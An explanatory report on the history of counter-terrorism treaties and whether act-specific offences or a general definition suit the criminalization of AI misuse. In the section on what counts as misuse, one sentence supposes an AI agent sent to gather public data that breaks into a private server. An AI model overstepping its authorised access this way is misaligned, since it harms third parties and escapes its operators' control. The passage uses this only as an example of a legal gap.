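# Sectoral counter-terrorism conventions as a model for governing AI misuse

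## What is the choice between punishing specific acts and defining the harm?

The sectoral counter-terrorism conventions are treaties that oblige states to punish particular acts, such as hijacking an aircraft, taking hostages and bombing public places. States have adopted them one at a time since 1963, and the international lawyer Ben Saul counts 19 in *Defining Terrorism in International Law* (2021). Over the same decades, states tried and failed to agree on a general legal definition of terrorism. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). They can criminalize particular harmful uses of AI, or try to define what makes it dangerous and regulate whatever fits that definition.

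The choice affects what a court has to decide. Under a law against seizing an aircraft, which the 1970 hijacking convention calls for, the court asks whether the accused took control of the plane by force or threat, regardless of the hijacker's cause. Under a law against "terrorism", the court must also decide what the violence was for, and lawmakers must first settle whose violence counts. States have never agreed on that. Saul explains that some want to condemn violence by states and exempt armed struggle against occupation, while others want the word to cover non-state groups whatever their motive.

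Several countries have passed laws against using AI to make a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. A court applying such a law needs the image, the person in it and some evidence about consent. A law against "dangerous AI" would give the court far fewer concrete facts to look for. Unlike terrorism, which is something people do, dangerousness is a property of a machine, and it varies with use. The same language model may help one user fix a program and another write a fraudulent email. Lawyers call this capacity for both lawful and harmful purposes dual use. Drafters would also have to decide who commits the crime: the company that trains the model, the company that sells it, or the user who types the request.

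### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into as many as four elements, and the prosecutor has to prove each one to win the case. The conduct is what the accused did. The circumstances are facts that have to hold at the time, such as the absence of consent. The result is a consequence of the conduct, and only some offences need one. Murder needs a death, for example, but a hijacking is complete even if the plane lands safely. The mental element is the accused's intention, knowledge or carelessness. For the sexual image, the conduct might be sending it, and the circumstance might be that the person shown did not consent. The mental element would be knowledge that the person did not consent, or recklessness about it. *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence and Crime* (Peralta, Velasco and Cassuto, 2025) describes an Australian bill of 2024 that covers recklessness.

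General definitions of terrorism have the same parts but rely mostly on the mental element. In 2011 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, a UN-backed court, held that customary international law already contained a crime of transnational terrorism. *Defining terrorism*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), sets out the tribunal's formula: a criminal act such as murder or arson, an intent to spread fear or coerce an authority, and a cross-border link. Saul and other lawyers criticised the ruling heavily, and few accepted it. The formula still shows how a general definition works. Many crimes could meet the first requirement, so whether an act counts as terrorism depends almost entirely on its purpose, which is the element an accused person can most easily dispute.

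Criminal law has to be more precise than policy because a conviction can take away a person's liberty. A science ministry can fund research on "dangerous AI" for years without settling the borderline cases, and can change its mind about them later, but a judge passing sentence does not have that freedom. Under the principle of legality, nobody should face trial for an act that was not a crime at the time, and the law has to set out both crime and penalty clearly in advance. UNODC also warns that without an agreed definition, governments can stretch the word "terrorism" to cover acts that are not terrorist and sometimes not even criminal.

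### Why crimes that cross borders need treaties

A law that punishes specific acts can miss a new kind of harm, as happened in the Philippines in May 2000. The Love Bug computer virus had disabled machines around the world, at a cost of nearly 10 billion dollars by some estimates. Investigators there had a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but no law that fit what he was suspected of doing. They tried a 1998 law against the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards and passwords, but a senior justice official ruled that it did not apply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. Part of the problem was intent. A government memorandum, quoted in *Lack of law for Love Bug case* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, described a hacker's intention as "not to defraud but to destroy files." The Philippine Congress passed an e-commerce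 law a month after the outbreak, but prosecutors could not apply it retroactively, as Cutler (2000) reported for Voice of America in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, and de Guzman went free.

The United States, where the virus had done much of its damage, wanted to try de Guzman. But a state can enforce its criminal law only where it has authority. Neil Boister, a scholar of transnational criminal law, writes that sovereignty gives states their own criminal law but also makes them depend on one another once a suspect is abroad. The usual remedy is extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another. It normally requires double criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both states. According to a US Congress report on one extradition treaty, conduct that is a crime in the United States but not in the partner country is not extraditable. The gap in Philippine law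 that freed de Guzman at home therefore also obstructed his extradition to the United States. Three years later the FBI was still seeking his extradition, according to the Philippine Star's *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003).

Double criminality does not require the two countries to have identical offences. Under the United Nations' *Model Treaty on Extradition* (1990), a template for agreements between two states, the offences can have different names and elements, because the test is applied to the conduct as a whole. A swindler who clones a victim's voice with AI has committed fraud under most criminal codes, whatever the tool. The condition matters when the conduct itself is new. For example, making a fake sexual image of someone and never showing it to anybody could be a crime in one country and legal in another.

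A treaty among many states closes that kind of gap by requiring each of them to create the same offence. The sectoral conventions add a duty to extradite or prosecute, so a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either hand that person over or submit the case to its own prosecutors. States gave similar reasons in the preamble to the UN convention against cybercrime (text from the Council of the EU), where they said they wanted common offences and were determined to "deny safe havens" to offenders.

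Even when both states punish the act, the political offence exception can still block extradition. It lets a state refuse extradition for crimes it regards as political, and the UN model treaty requires the state to refuse. Arnold & Porter's *International Extradition* (2020) explains that the exception is aimed at charges such as treason and espionage, which governments can use against their opponents. It has also protected assassins. After a Macedonian separatist killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister in France in 1934, Italian courts relied on it to refuse to extradite the fugitives. Saul notes that only a few of the later sectoral conventions exclude the exception for the crimes they cover. In cases of AI misuse, it would probably matter little for fraud or child abuse, but someone who fabricates a video to bring down a government would have a better chance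 of invoking it.

Extradition treaties can either name each extraditable crime or apply a general test, according to a commentary from AALCO, a legal consultative body of Asian and African states. Most treaties of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries used lists. Modern ones have largely replaced them with the general test of double criminality, according to Arnold & Porter. This shift is weaker evidence against legislating act by act than it may seem, because courts apply double criminality by checking whether the conduct is a crime in both countries, whose laws already define specific offences. A general formula for dangerous AI would have no such existing offences to rely on.

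### What else a definition can do

A definition can be used to create a crime, trigger duties on companies, or set an institution's agenda. The wording can be much looser for the last two purposes than for the first.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 uses a definition to determine which companies have a duty. It covers public websites, online services and applications that mainly provide a forum for content from users. These businesses must remove an intimate image within 48 hours after the person shown reports that it was posted without consent. It is unclear how much user content a service needs to meet the definition, but a firm in doubt can seek advice or simply comply, and the usual penalty for guessing wrong is financial. A definition of dangerous AI could similarly determine which models developers have to test before release. It could err on the side of including too many models without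 making anyone a criminal.

Wording meant only to set an agenda can be looser still. The UN General Assembly's 1994 condemnation of terrorism was loose enough to pass without a vote, and it did not make anything a crime. UNODC treats such UN wordings as "guidance benchmarks" for states. On AI, the Assembly has called for systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy", and Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, take that phrase as a sign of common ground. The phrase is too vague to support a prosecution, but it is good enough to start a negotiation. Villalobos and Maas would build on such phrases through a framework convention, a treaty of broad commitments whose members add the detail in later agreements called protocols.

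However, loose wording can also do harm outside the criminal courts. Governments use definitions of terrorism to decide whose assets to freeze, which can hurt a person badly without any trial. A shared word may also conceal disagreement. Baumer-Schuppli, in *The Proliferation of Definitions of Terrorism in International Law*, argues that terrorism laws serve mainly to identify a common enemy, and that rival definitions undermine even that. Still, these uses are separate from criminal law, so a definition of dangerous AI could be unusable for defining a crime but work well as the remit of a testing institute.

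### What counts as AI misuse

AI misuse here means a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause or prepare unlawful harm. Peralta and colleagues define "malicious purposes" similarly, as intentional use "to cause unlawful harm or benefit without right," which also covers dishonest gain. Some writers use "misuse" more broadly. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, for instance, divides it into intentional and accidental misuse. The narrower sense suits a discussion of criminal law because criminal liability often depends on what the accused intended.

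A list of deliberate crimes leaves out accidents, such as a diagnostic program that misreads a scan. It would also mostly miss systems that act against their operators' wishes, such as an AI agent that is sent to collect public data and breaks into a private server. The victim may be no better off than a human hacker's victim, but no person intended the harm. Careless operators are a harder case. Peralta and colleagues would not let anyone escape liability by pointing to a system's complexity or autonomy, and Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) took up the wider problem of criminal liability in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for a Council of Europe committee. Misuse is therefore one part of the danger, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) list it among several severe global risks in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*.

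The question is whether states would do better with act-specific offences, each defined by particular conduct and intent, or with one general definition of dangerous AI. States have used the first method in the sectoral conventions for some sixty years. Attempts at a general definition can stall, as with the UN's draft comprehensive convention on terrorism, which is still unfinished.

### Whether anyone has proposed such a treaty

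Lawyers call treaties of this kind suppression conventions, and the crimes they give rise to belong to transnational criminal law. Searches under both terms found no published proposal that models an AI treaty directly on the sectoral conventions, though one may exist under another name. The better-known proposals use other models. Villalobos and Maas survey several, including bans on autonomous weapons inspired by the treaties on blinding lasers and landmines, moratoria on certain kinds of system, and a convention setting safety rules for AI development. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025) may sound closer because it proposes a binding treaty with annexes for particular sectors, but it draws on arms control, climate agreements and data protection.

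Villalobos and Maas also argue against a piecemeal approach, in which each treaty deals with an isolated issue and sets up no process for the next. They fear that a single narrow treaty, agreed in haste, could lock in the law on AI for decades because treaties are so hard to amend. They acknowledge that the alternative, a framework convention filled out by later protocols, can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the framework convention on climate change. They recommend a hybrid, with firm obligations where states already agree and broad ones elsewhere. The terrorism conventions partly address the worry about amendment, since states wrote another treaty when a new kind of attack appeared, but this left gaps and meant that states acted late.

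The closest published text to a list of AI crimes is a model for national laws, not a treaty, which Peralta and colleagues wrote with EU funding for legislatures in Latin America and the Caribbean. It contains offences of using AI for fraud, for attacks on critical infrastructure and for making child abuse material, as well as tool offences, which punish people who make or supply a system intended for crime. Several of its definitions come from the UN conventions on organised crime and cybercrime. A catch-all clause goes beyond the list by allowing a heavier sentence for using AI in "any other serious offenses". The drafters hoped that similar laws would ease the problem of double criminality, which they kept as a condition of extradition. But each country can adopt the text whole, in part or with changes, so a suspect could still find a neighbouring state that had left out the relevant article.

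## Why have states not agreed on a definition of terrorism, and what has that cost?

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, produced the first treaty definition of terrorism in 1937. It had begun work in 1934, when the murder of King Alexander and the failed attempt to extradite the suspects raised fears of a wider conflict. The Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism covered criminal acts against a state "intended or calculated to create a state of terror" in the minds of specific people or the general public. It also listed the acts its members had to punish. Saul calls this definition circular because it defines terrorism in terms of terror. Critics at the time warned that the phrase was ambiguous and open to abuse.

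The treaty also kept the political offence exception, so a court could still have refused extradition on that ground, which was the problem that had prompted the treaty. The drafters retained it because authoritarian governments were gaining power in the 1930s and many states wanted to protect asylum and keep control over extradition. War broke out two years after the treaty was signed, the League collapsed, and the convention never entered into force.

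### From Munich to Rome

After 1945 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts treaties, treated terrorism as something governments do to one another. Its 1954 draft code of international crimes mentioned terrorism as a form of aggression between states but did not define it. A 1991 draft covered organizing, financing or tolerating acts of terror against another state. The commission dropped the offence from its final text in 1996.

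After Palestinian militants attacked Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, the United States proposed a new treaty. According to a Cambridge University Press chapter with the same title as Saul's article, the American draft covered killing, seriously injuring or kidnapping someone, where the act had an international element and aimed to damage a state's interests or win concessions from it. The draft excluded acts by or against soldiers in the course of military hostilities, so a guerrilla movement at war could have attacked an army without committing the offence.

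Arab and African states and China opposed the draft anyway, because they saw it as another attempt to criminalize national liberation movements. They had some grounds for this, since the exemption for hostilities would not apply if a movement was too loosely organized, or the fighting too sporadic, to count as an armed conflict under the law of war. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly former colonies, wanted the UN to condemn Israel's occupation of Palestine and South African apartheid instead.

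In December 1972 the General Assembly set up a committee on terrorism by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, a United Nations page on the 2025 session of the talks, gives the title of the original agenda item, which paired the prevention of terrorism with a study of its causes in "misery, frustration, grievance and despair". One delegate quoted a Latin maxim that every legal definition is perilous. The committee ended its debates in 1979 without agreeing on a definition of terrorism, its causes or what to do about it.

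States had the same dispute over the narrower treaties but still adopted them. In 1973 they adopted a convention against attacks on diplomats and other protected officials. To get it passed, they attached it to a resolution declaring that it could not prejudice the right of peoples to fight colonialism, foreign occupation or apartheid. Burundi then announced that it would not apply the convention to members of liberation movements it recognized. Italy replied that it could not treat Burundi's accession as valid until Burundi withdrew the reservation. Even so, 180 states had joined the convention by January 2024, according to the Cambridge chapter.

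The mood at the UN improved after the Cold War. The Assembly's 1994 declaration condemned criminal acts meant to provoke a state of terror "for political purposes" and called them unjustifiable whatever the cause. Its wording was close to that of 1937, apart from the reference to politics. But the 118 states of the Non-Aligned Movement and the 56 of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), whose memberships overlap, still wanted a legal definition that distinguished terrorism from struggles for self-determination.

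The draft statute for the International Criminal Court, negotiated in Rome in 1998, contained three terrorism offences. The first was violence against another state meant to create terror, the second was a list of crimes from six sectoral conventions, and the third was indiscriminate violence with weapons or explosives. Saul reports that 34 states spoke in favour of including terrorism and 23 against. Many of the opponents considered it a serious crime but wanted a clearer definition first. Others feared that it would politicize the court, or thought national courts better suited to the cases. The conference left out all three offences and regretted in a resolution that it could find "no generally acceptable definition". The lack of a definition cannot fully explain the decision, because the second offence did not need one.

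### The definition in the draft comprehensive convention

India had proposed a comprehensive convention in 1996, and serious negotiation began in 1999. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the talks urgency, and by 2002 negotiators had agreed on most of the 27 articles, including the definition. The United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2010), a report by the working group on the draft, contains the text of article 2. It has the following elements:

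- **Conduct:** anything at all, since the offender may act "by any means".
- **Circumstance:** the person acts unlawfully.
- **Result:** the act causes death or serious injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or damage to property that brings or is likely to bring major economic loss. Property includes public places, transport systems and infrastructure such as banks and information networks.
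- **Mental element:** the person acts intentionally, and the purpose of the conduct is to intimidate a population or to make a government or international organization do something or refrain from it.

The purpose has to appear from the "nature or context" of the conduct, so a court should be able to infer it from the facts without a confession. Attempts, complicity and "credible and serious" threats are also offences.

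Someone who blows up an electricity substation to make a government release prisoners meets every element of the draft definition, even if nobody is hurt. A gang that destroys the same substation to extort money from a private power company would probably fall outside it, because the gang is not trying to coerce a government or frighten the public. Activists who wreck a pipeline to force a change in energy policy would seem to fall inside it. Some national laws exempt protest that is not meant to kill, injure or endanger the public, but Saul points out that the draft has no such exception. The draft also does not require a political or religious motive, and it does not exempt those who attack a tyrant.

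The drafters meant to leave the sectoral conventions in place. Under article 4, when a sectoral convention and the general convention cover the same act, the sectoral one prevails between states that have joined both. The general definition would therefore mostly fill gaps left by the sectoral conventions.

### The exclusion clause

Negotiators agreed on this definition but not on whom to exempt from it. In 2002 the coordinator of the talks circulated an exclusion clause that followed the 1997 convention against terrorist bombings. The OIC, then called the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed a rival version that differed in only a few words.

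| | Coordinator's text | OIC's text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose activities in war fall outside the convention | "armed forces during an armed conflict" | "the parties during an armed conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation" |
| When the official activities of a state's military fall outside it in peacetime | When they are "governed by other rules of international law" | When they are "in conformity with international law" |

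A farmer in occupied territory who belongs to no armed group might agree to plant a single bomb for one. If the bomb kills two of the occupier's soldiers, and his aim is to make the occupier withdraw, he has killed intentionally to compel a government. He is also a civilian with no combatant's right to fight, so his act meets the definition in article 2.

Under the coordinator's wording, the exclusion would not cover the farmer, because he is not a member of any armed forces. If he fled abroad, the country he fled to would have to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors as terrorism. Under the OIC's wording, his lawyer could argue that the bombing was an activity of one of the parties to the conflict, which would take it outside the convention. If that argument succeeded, the country he fled to would have no duty under the convention to do either. The occupying power could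 still charge him with murder, because both versions leave other laws intact.

If the farmer were instead a full-time fighter in an organized armed group, the two texts would probably lead to the same result. Saul argues that "armed forces" in the law of war already includes the forces of non-state groups, and that occupation already counts as armed conflict. On his reading, the OIC's changes are unnecessary, except perhaps for civilians like the farmer who take part in the fighting. Some states read "armed forces" as meaning only government troops, and on that reading the two texts would differ much more.

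The peacetime wording matters more for governments. If soldiers on duty fired on unarmed demonstrators, some of them foreigners, to frighten the rest off the streets, the coordinator's text would exclude the shooting from the convention because human rights law governs it. Under the OIC's text, the soldiers would remain liable as terrorists because the shooting violates that law. The OIC wanted the convention to cover excessive violence by states.

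The coordinator proposed a new package in 2007. It kept the disputed words but added that excluded acts "remain punishable" under other laws, and that the convention did not affect acts lawful in war. Three years later the coordinator, Maria Telalian of Greece, reported that a substantial group of states would accept it. Others preferred the earlier proposals or wanted more time. Some would not commit until they heard whether the opponents of the 2002 text would accept the new one.

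### Whether the obstacle is political

Saul thinks the obstacle is political, not technical, since a treaty can define anything its members choose. The history of the exclusion clause supports him. States had already accepted similar wording on military activities in the 1997 bombing convention, as some delegates pointed out in 2010, and had just accepted it again in a civil aviation treaty. If the wording were unworkable, it should have caused deadlock in those negotiations too. Saul also suggests that the convention could remove the doubt about "armed forces" simply by stating that the term includes non-state forces, though this would not reconcile states that want different people exempted.

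Groups of like-minded states have also defined terrorism. The Arab League did so in 1998, the OIC and the African Union in 1999, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2001. The first three exempted struggles for self-determination, the issue that had divided the UN.

However, their definitions also show the limits of Saul's diagnosis, because political agreement did not make them precise enough for a criminal court. Some cover threats to the "stability" of a state or the "honour" of individuals, and Saul himself finds many of them too loose to satisfy the principle of legality. A UN deal on the exclusion clause would likewise leave the question of protest open. AI lawmakers face a version of the exclusion clause dispute whenever they decide whether to exempt the military.

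### A duty to punish an undefined crime

For most of the twentieth century, the lack of a definition did fairly little harm. States prosecuted terrorists for murder, arson or offences against national security, and the sectoral conventions covered many of the cases that crossed borders. That changed after 11 September 2001, when the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1373 under its power to bind all states. The resolution required every state to make terrorist acts a crime in its own law but did not define them. Saul observes that the word "terrorist" now had international legal consequences for the first time.

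Governments defined terrorism themselves, and some chose definitions that suited them politically. Saul cites national definitions that include public disorder (Egypt), sectarian strife (Iraq), subversion of the constitution (Peru) and violation of honour (Saudi Arabia). The resolution also obliged states to punish preparation and support for terrorism. These offences are often vague, and they become vaguer when terrorism itself is not clearly defined.

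One effect of having no agreed definition is that states find it harder to cooperate. Extradition usually requires double criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries, so it can fail if they define terrorism differently. The country holding the suspect may also have no law under which it can prosecute an act committed abroad. This is probably less of a problem for completed attacks, because a bomber who has killed people has committed murder in both countries, however they define terrorism. Someone who raised money or recruited members is harder to extradite, because that conduct may be a crime only where it counts as support for terrorism. Refusing extradition is sometimes the right outcome, as when a state has labelled a dissident a terrorist.

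Broad laws have also reached people who were not violent. In 2021 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported that some member states might be extending counter-terrorism measures to non-violent movements, public protests and non-governmental organizations. *Draft protocol amending the Council of Europe Convention* (Corlăţean, 2025) cites this finding as a reason to define terrorism as precisely as possible. But the agency was reviewing the effects of a 2017 EU directive that already contained a common definition. The lack of a UN definition therefore cannot explain all of the abuse, and a shared definition does not prevent abuse unless it is narrow.

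Defining terrorism has also caused problems in armed conflict. British and Australian laws treat fighting by armed groups against a state as terrorism even when the groups attack only soldiers and obey the law of war. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court accepted that international law does not forbid this. Saul objects that this approach weakens a group's incentive to spare civilians, since its members count as terrorists either way. He adds that some terrorism offences conflict with the protection the law of war gives medical staff and aid workers.

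Human rights bodies and civil society groups protested, and in 2004 the Security Council partly addressed the problem in resolution 1566. The resolution described terrorism as an act that meets all three of these conditions. The person must intend death or serious injury, or take hostages. The purpose must be to provoke terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organization. The act must already be an offence under one of the sectoral conventions. The UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism at the time was satisfied with this formula because it tied the term "terrorism" to crimes that states had already negotiated and defined.

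The formula has the same gaps as the treaties it relies on. None of them covers small-arms attacks as such, so gunmen who shoot people in the street, as in Mumbai in 2008, could fall outside the formula. It also leaves out attacks on property, power supplies and financial systems, and many of the treaties do not cover purely domestic attacks. The Council did not require states to change their laws to match, and Saul finds that the resolution has had little apparent influence.

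### The case for a general definition

Despite his criticisms, Saul believes the world urgently needs a precise definition that respects human rights. He grants that prosecutors can usually charge terrorist violence as an ordinary crime. But a definition can express condemnation of violence meant to coerce a government or frighten the public, make extradition easier, and close the gaps between the sectoral conventions.

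The Special Tribunal for Lebanon ruled in 2011 that states had already agreed on a definition of terrorism. It was interpreting Lebanese law to try people accused of bombings in 2005. Customary international law arises from the consistent practice of states rather than from treaties, so the judges cited 37 national terrorism laws as evidence of a shared view. They considered adding a political motive to the definition, which would have narrowed the crime, but concluded that custom did not yet require one.

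Saul's main objection is that the 37 laws do not agree. They include the Egyptian, Iraqi, Peruvian and Saudi laws described above, and an Uzbek law about harm to sovereignty and territorial integrity. The tribunal also mixed laws on domestic terrorism with laws on international terrorism, and criminal definitions with definitions written for other purposes. It left out some 160 states, whose laws vary even more. Resolution 1566 does not support the tribunal's case either, because the Council limited the resolution's definition to offences in the sectoral conventions and the tribunal did not limit its own in this way. The main objection is persuasive because the presence of the word "terrorism" in all these laws is weak evidence that the states meant the same thing by it.

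European states have since tried to reach agreement by treaty. The Council of Europe, an organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on preventing terrorism in 2005. The convention had no definition of its own and relied on a list of eleven sectoral treaties and protocols. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2025), a group of experts found in 2019 that the list no longer covered every form of terrorism in Europe and that adding newer treaties would not solve the problem. This finding counts against relying on sectoral treaties alone, since it comes from an organization that had done so for fourteen years.

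The Council of Europe adopted a protocol to add a general definition on 9 July 2025, as Plachta (2025) reported in *Council of Europe Adopts Protocol Amending the Convention*. The protocol keeps the old list of treaties and adds ten kinds of act, including attacks on life, kidnapping, cutting off water or power, and interference that extensively damages computer systems. The text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Protocol amending the Council of Europe Convention on the Prevention of Terrorism* (2026). An act from the new list counts as terrorism only under these conditions:

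- It is already a crime under national law, and the person commits it intentionally.
- Its nature or context means that it may seriously damage a country or an international organization.
- The person aims to seriously intimidate a population, to unduly compel a government or international organization, or to seriously destabilize or destroy a country's or organization's fundamental structures.

A gunman who shoots shoppers to terrorize a city could meet this definition without breaching any of the sectoral conventions. The critics were more worried about the aim of destabilizing fundamental structures. Saul, by then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, advised the drafters in October 2024 to delete it, arguing that it was unclear what those structures were and that "destabilising" them was too low a threshold. He also asked for exceptions for humanitarian work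 and democratic protest. Switzerland and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's human rights office called the aim vague too and wanted an exception for legitimate activities.

The drafters kept the aim and did not add the exceptions. They stated in the explanatory report that the definition should not be used against non-violent attempts to change a country's political structures. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a court could read the protocol more broadly. Corlăţean, writing for the organization's Parliamentary Assembly, supported a common definition but recommended that the offence of making threats cover only "credible and serious" ones. The UN draft includes that limit, but the final European text has only the word "threatening".

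The protocol was not yet in force in mid-2026. The EU and ten states signed it on 26 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database listed no ratifications at that stage. Belgium's signature on 24 June brought the number of signatories to twelve (Council of Europe, 2026). All parties to the 2005 convention must ratify the protocol before it takes effect. If they have not all done so within three years of its opening for signature, ratification by two thirds of them will bring it into force among those that have ratified. States can also agree to apply it provisionally. Agence Europe's *European Union and Council of Europe now share same definition* (2026) reports an expectation that the protocol will ease extradition and legal assistance once in force. That is plausible for offences such as preparation and support, where differences between national laws matter most, but no cases have tested it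 yet.

### The UN talks in 2026

The UN draft has moved much less. On 1 July 2026 the General Assembly reviewed its counter-terrorism strategy, which it had adopted by consensus in 2006 and renewed by consensus since. This time the United States called for a vote, and the resolution passed 140 to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records their reasons, which had little to do with defining terrorism. The American delegate called the text "bloated" and objected to its references to gender and diversity, and the Israeli delegate thought it outdated and repetitive.

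In the same resolution, the Assembly urged states to make every effort to conclude the comprehensive convention and to consider measures against terrorist use of new technologies, including AI. Mexico's delegate blamed "legal vagueness and fragmentation" and asked for an agreed definition. India's delegate complained that the lack of a universal legal framework hurt the fight against terrorism, according to Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*. In *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform*, Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026) fault the review on other grounds, mainly that it again left human rights protections weak.

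The Assembly's legal body, the Sixth Committee, does the detailed work. Its working group on the draft met only twice in autumn 2025. In the committee's debate that session, delegates again asked to separate terrorism from struggles against foreign occupation, and some condemned terrorism by states. Others thought it too early to hold a conference to negotiate the convention while states disagreed on key concepts. These are largely the positions that Telalian described in 2010. The committee then renewed the group's mandate for another year without a vote.

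The committee discussed the subject again from 5 to 7 October 2026. India's delegate, Biplab Kumar Deb, called for early adoption of the convention and rejected any distinction between "good" and "bad" terrorism, according to The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026). The United Nations' page for the 2026 session, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, lists the debates but no result from the working group.

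India also wants a planned treaty on crimes against humanity to cover terrorism, according to IANS's *Terrorism should be considered crimes against humanity* (2026). Unless the treaty's drafters borrow their offences from the sectoral conventions, they will need a definition of terrorism, which states failed to agree on in Rome.

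## How do the sectoral conventions work without defining terrorism?

A sectoral convention describes an act and requires its members to punish it, so no court has to decide whether the act was terrorism. The words "terrorism" and "terrorist" do not appear in the 1970 hijacking convention or the 1973 convention on attacks against diplomats. States were already using this method for aviation when the UN argued over the American draft of 1972. Casey-Maslen (2023), in *International Counterterrorism Law*, explains that the UN then turned to sectoral treaties to avoid the dispute over liberation movements.

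### The 19 instruments

The United Nations' *International legal instruments* lists the treaties by subject. In order of date, they are:

| Year | Type | Act or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Convention | Acts that endanger safety on board an aircraft in flight |
| 1970 | Convention | Hijacking an aircraft |
| 1971 | Convention | Sabotaging an aircraft, or violence on board that endangers it |
| 1973 | Convention | Attacking diplomats and other protected officials |
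| 1979 | Convention | Taking hostages |
| 1980 | Convention | Stealing nuclear material, or unlawfully possessing, using or transferring it |
| 1988 | Protocol | Violence at international airports |
| 1988 | Convention | Seizing a ship or endangering its navigation |
| 1988 | Protocol | Similar acts against fixed platforms at sea |
| 1991 | Convention | Making or moving plastic explosives that lack a detectable marker |
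| 1997 | Convention | Bombing public places |
| 1999 | Convention | Financing terrorism |
| 2005 | Convention | Nuclear terrorism |
| 2005 | Amendment | Protecting nuclear facilities, and nuclear material in domestic use |
| 2005 | Protocol | Using a ship to further terrorism, or carrying certain materials or fugitives by sea |
| 2005 | Protocol | Matching changes for fixed platforms |
| 2010 | Convention | Using an aircraft as a weapon; cyber attacks on air navigation facilities |
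| 2010 | Protocol | Hijacking by technological means |
| 2014 | Protocol | Changes to the 1963 convention |

The total of 19 includes amendments to earlier treaties. The International Peace Institute (2012), a think tank, counted fourteen instruments and four amendments, and the 2014 protocol came later. All but two of the 19 require states to create offences, according to UNODC's teaching module *Treaty-based crimes of terrorism*. The exceptions appear to be the 1963 convention, which mainly lets an aircraft's commander restrain dangerous passengers, and the 1991 convention, which controls the production and movement of explosives.

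Most of the treaties followed an attack or a new method of attack. In September 1968, as hijackings multiplied, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, asked for a study on preventing them. Thirteen states wrote a draft in 1969, and a conference in The Hague adopted the convention in December 1970. It took effect ten months later, according to the Commonwealth. *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (2009), a commentary from Cambridge University Press, says states have seldom reacted so quickly to an international wrong.

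The 1988 treaties on ships and airports came after the 1985 hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro and the shootings at the Rome and Vienna airports later that year. The treaty on plastic explosives followed the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. The United States pressed for the bombings convention after an attack on its forces in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1996. The 2010 convention made it an offence to use an airliner as a weapon, nine years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But states did not always wait for an attack, and UNODC attributes some of the later treaties to broader changes in terrorism, including the potential use of weapons of mass destruction.

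### The hijacking convention, article by article

Article 1 of the hijacking convention, reprinted in the Irish Treaty Series' *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1976), defines the offence. A person commits it by unlawfully seizing or taking control of an aircraft in flight, while on board, by force, threat or any other form of intimidation. Attempting this, or helping as an accomplice on board, is also an offence. The article does not state a mental element, although seizing a plane by threats is hard to do unintentionally. The hijacker's cause is irrelevant, so a dissident escaping a dictatorship and a robber demanding a ransom commit the same crime.

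This precision leaves gaps. Because the offender has to be "on board", the article does not cover someone who directs the hijacking from the ground. The 2010 protocol extended the convention to other forms of hijacking, including those that use modern technology. Under article 3, a plane is in flight from the moment its doors close after boarding until one opens for passengers to leave, so a gang that storms a plane during boarding has not committed this offence.

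Article 3 also limits the convention to hijackings in which the plane takes off or lands outside the country where it is registered. A domestic flight qualifies if the hijacker diverts it abroad. If the plane never leaves its home country but the hijacker escapes to another one, the articles on custody, prosecution and extradition still apply. The convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft.

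Article 4 deals with jurisdiction, the legal authority of a state's courts to try a case. Many countries' courts would have none over a crime that foreigners committed in foreign airspace. The convention therefore requires several states to give their courts that authority:

- the state where the aircraft is registered;
- the state where it lands with the suspect still on board;
- the home state of the operator, if the operator has leased the aircraft without a crew;
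- any other member state where the suspect is present, unless it extradites the suspect to one of the states above.

The last of these removes safe havens. A hijacker who escapes after landing and is found years later in a country with no connection to the flight can still face trial there.

Under article 6, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must take the suspect into custody, or otherwise ensure that they stay, once it is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it. It must immediately begin a preliminary enquiry into the facts and help the suspect contact a representative of their country. It must also notify the other states concerned, report its findings to them and tell them whether it intends to prosecute.

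Article 7 contains the duty to extradite or prosecute. A state that does not extradite a suspect must submit the case to its prosecuting authorities "without exception whatsoever", wherever the hijacking took place. Those authorities must decide as they would for any ordinary serious offence.

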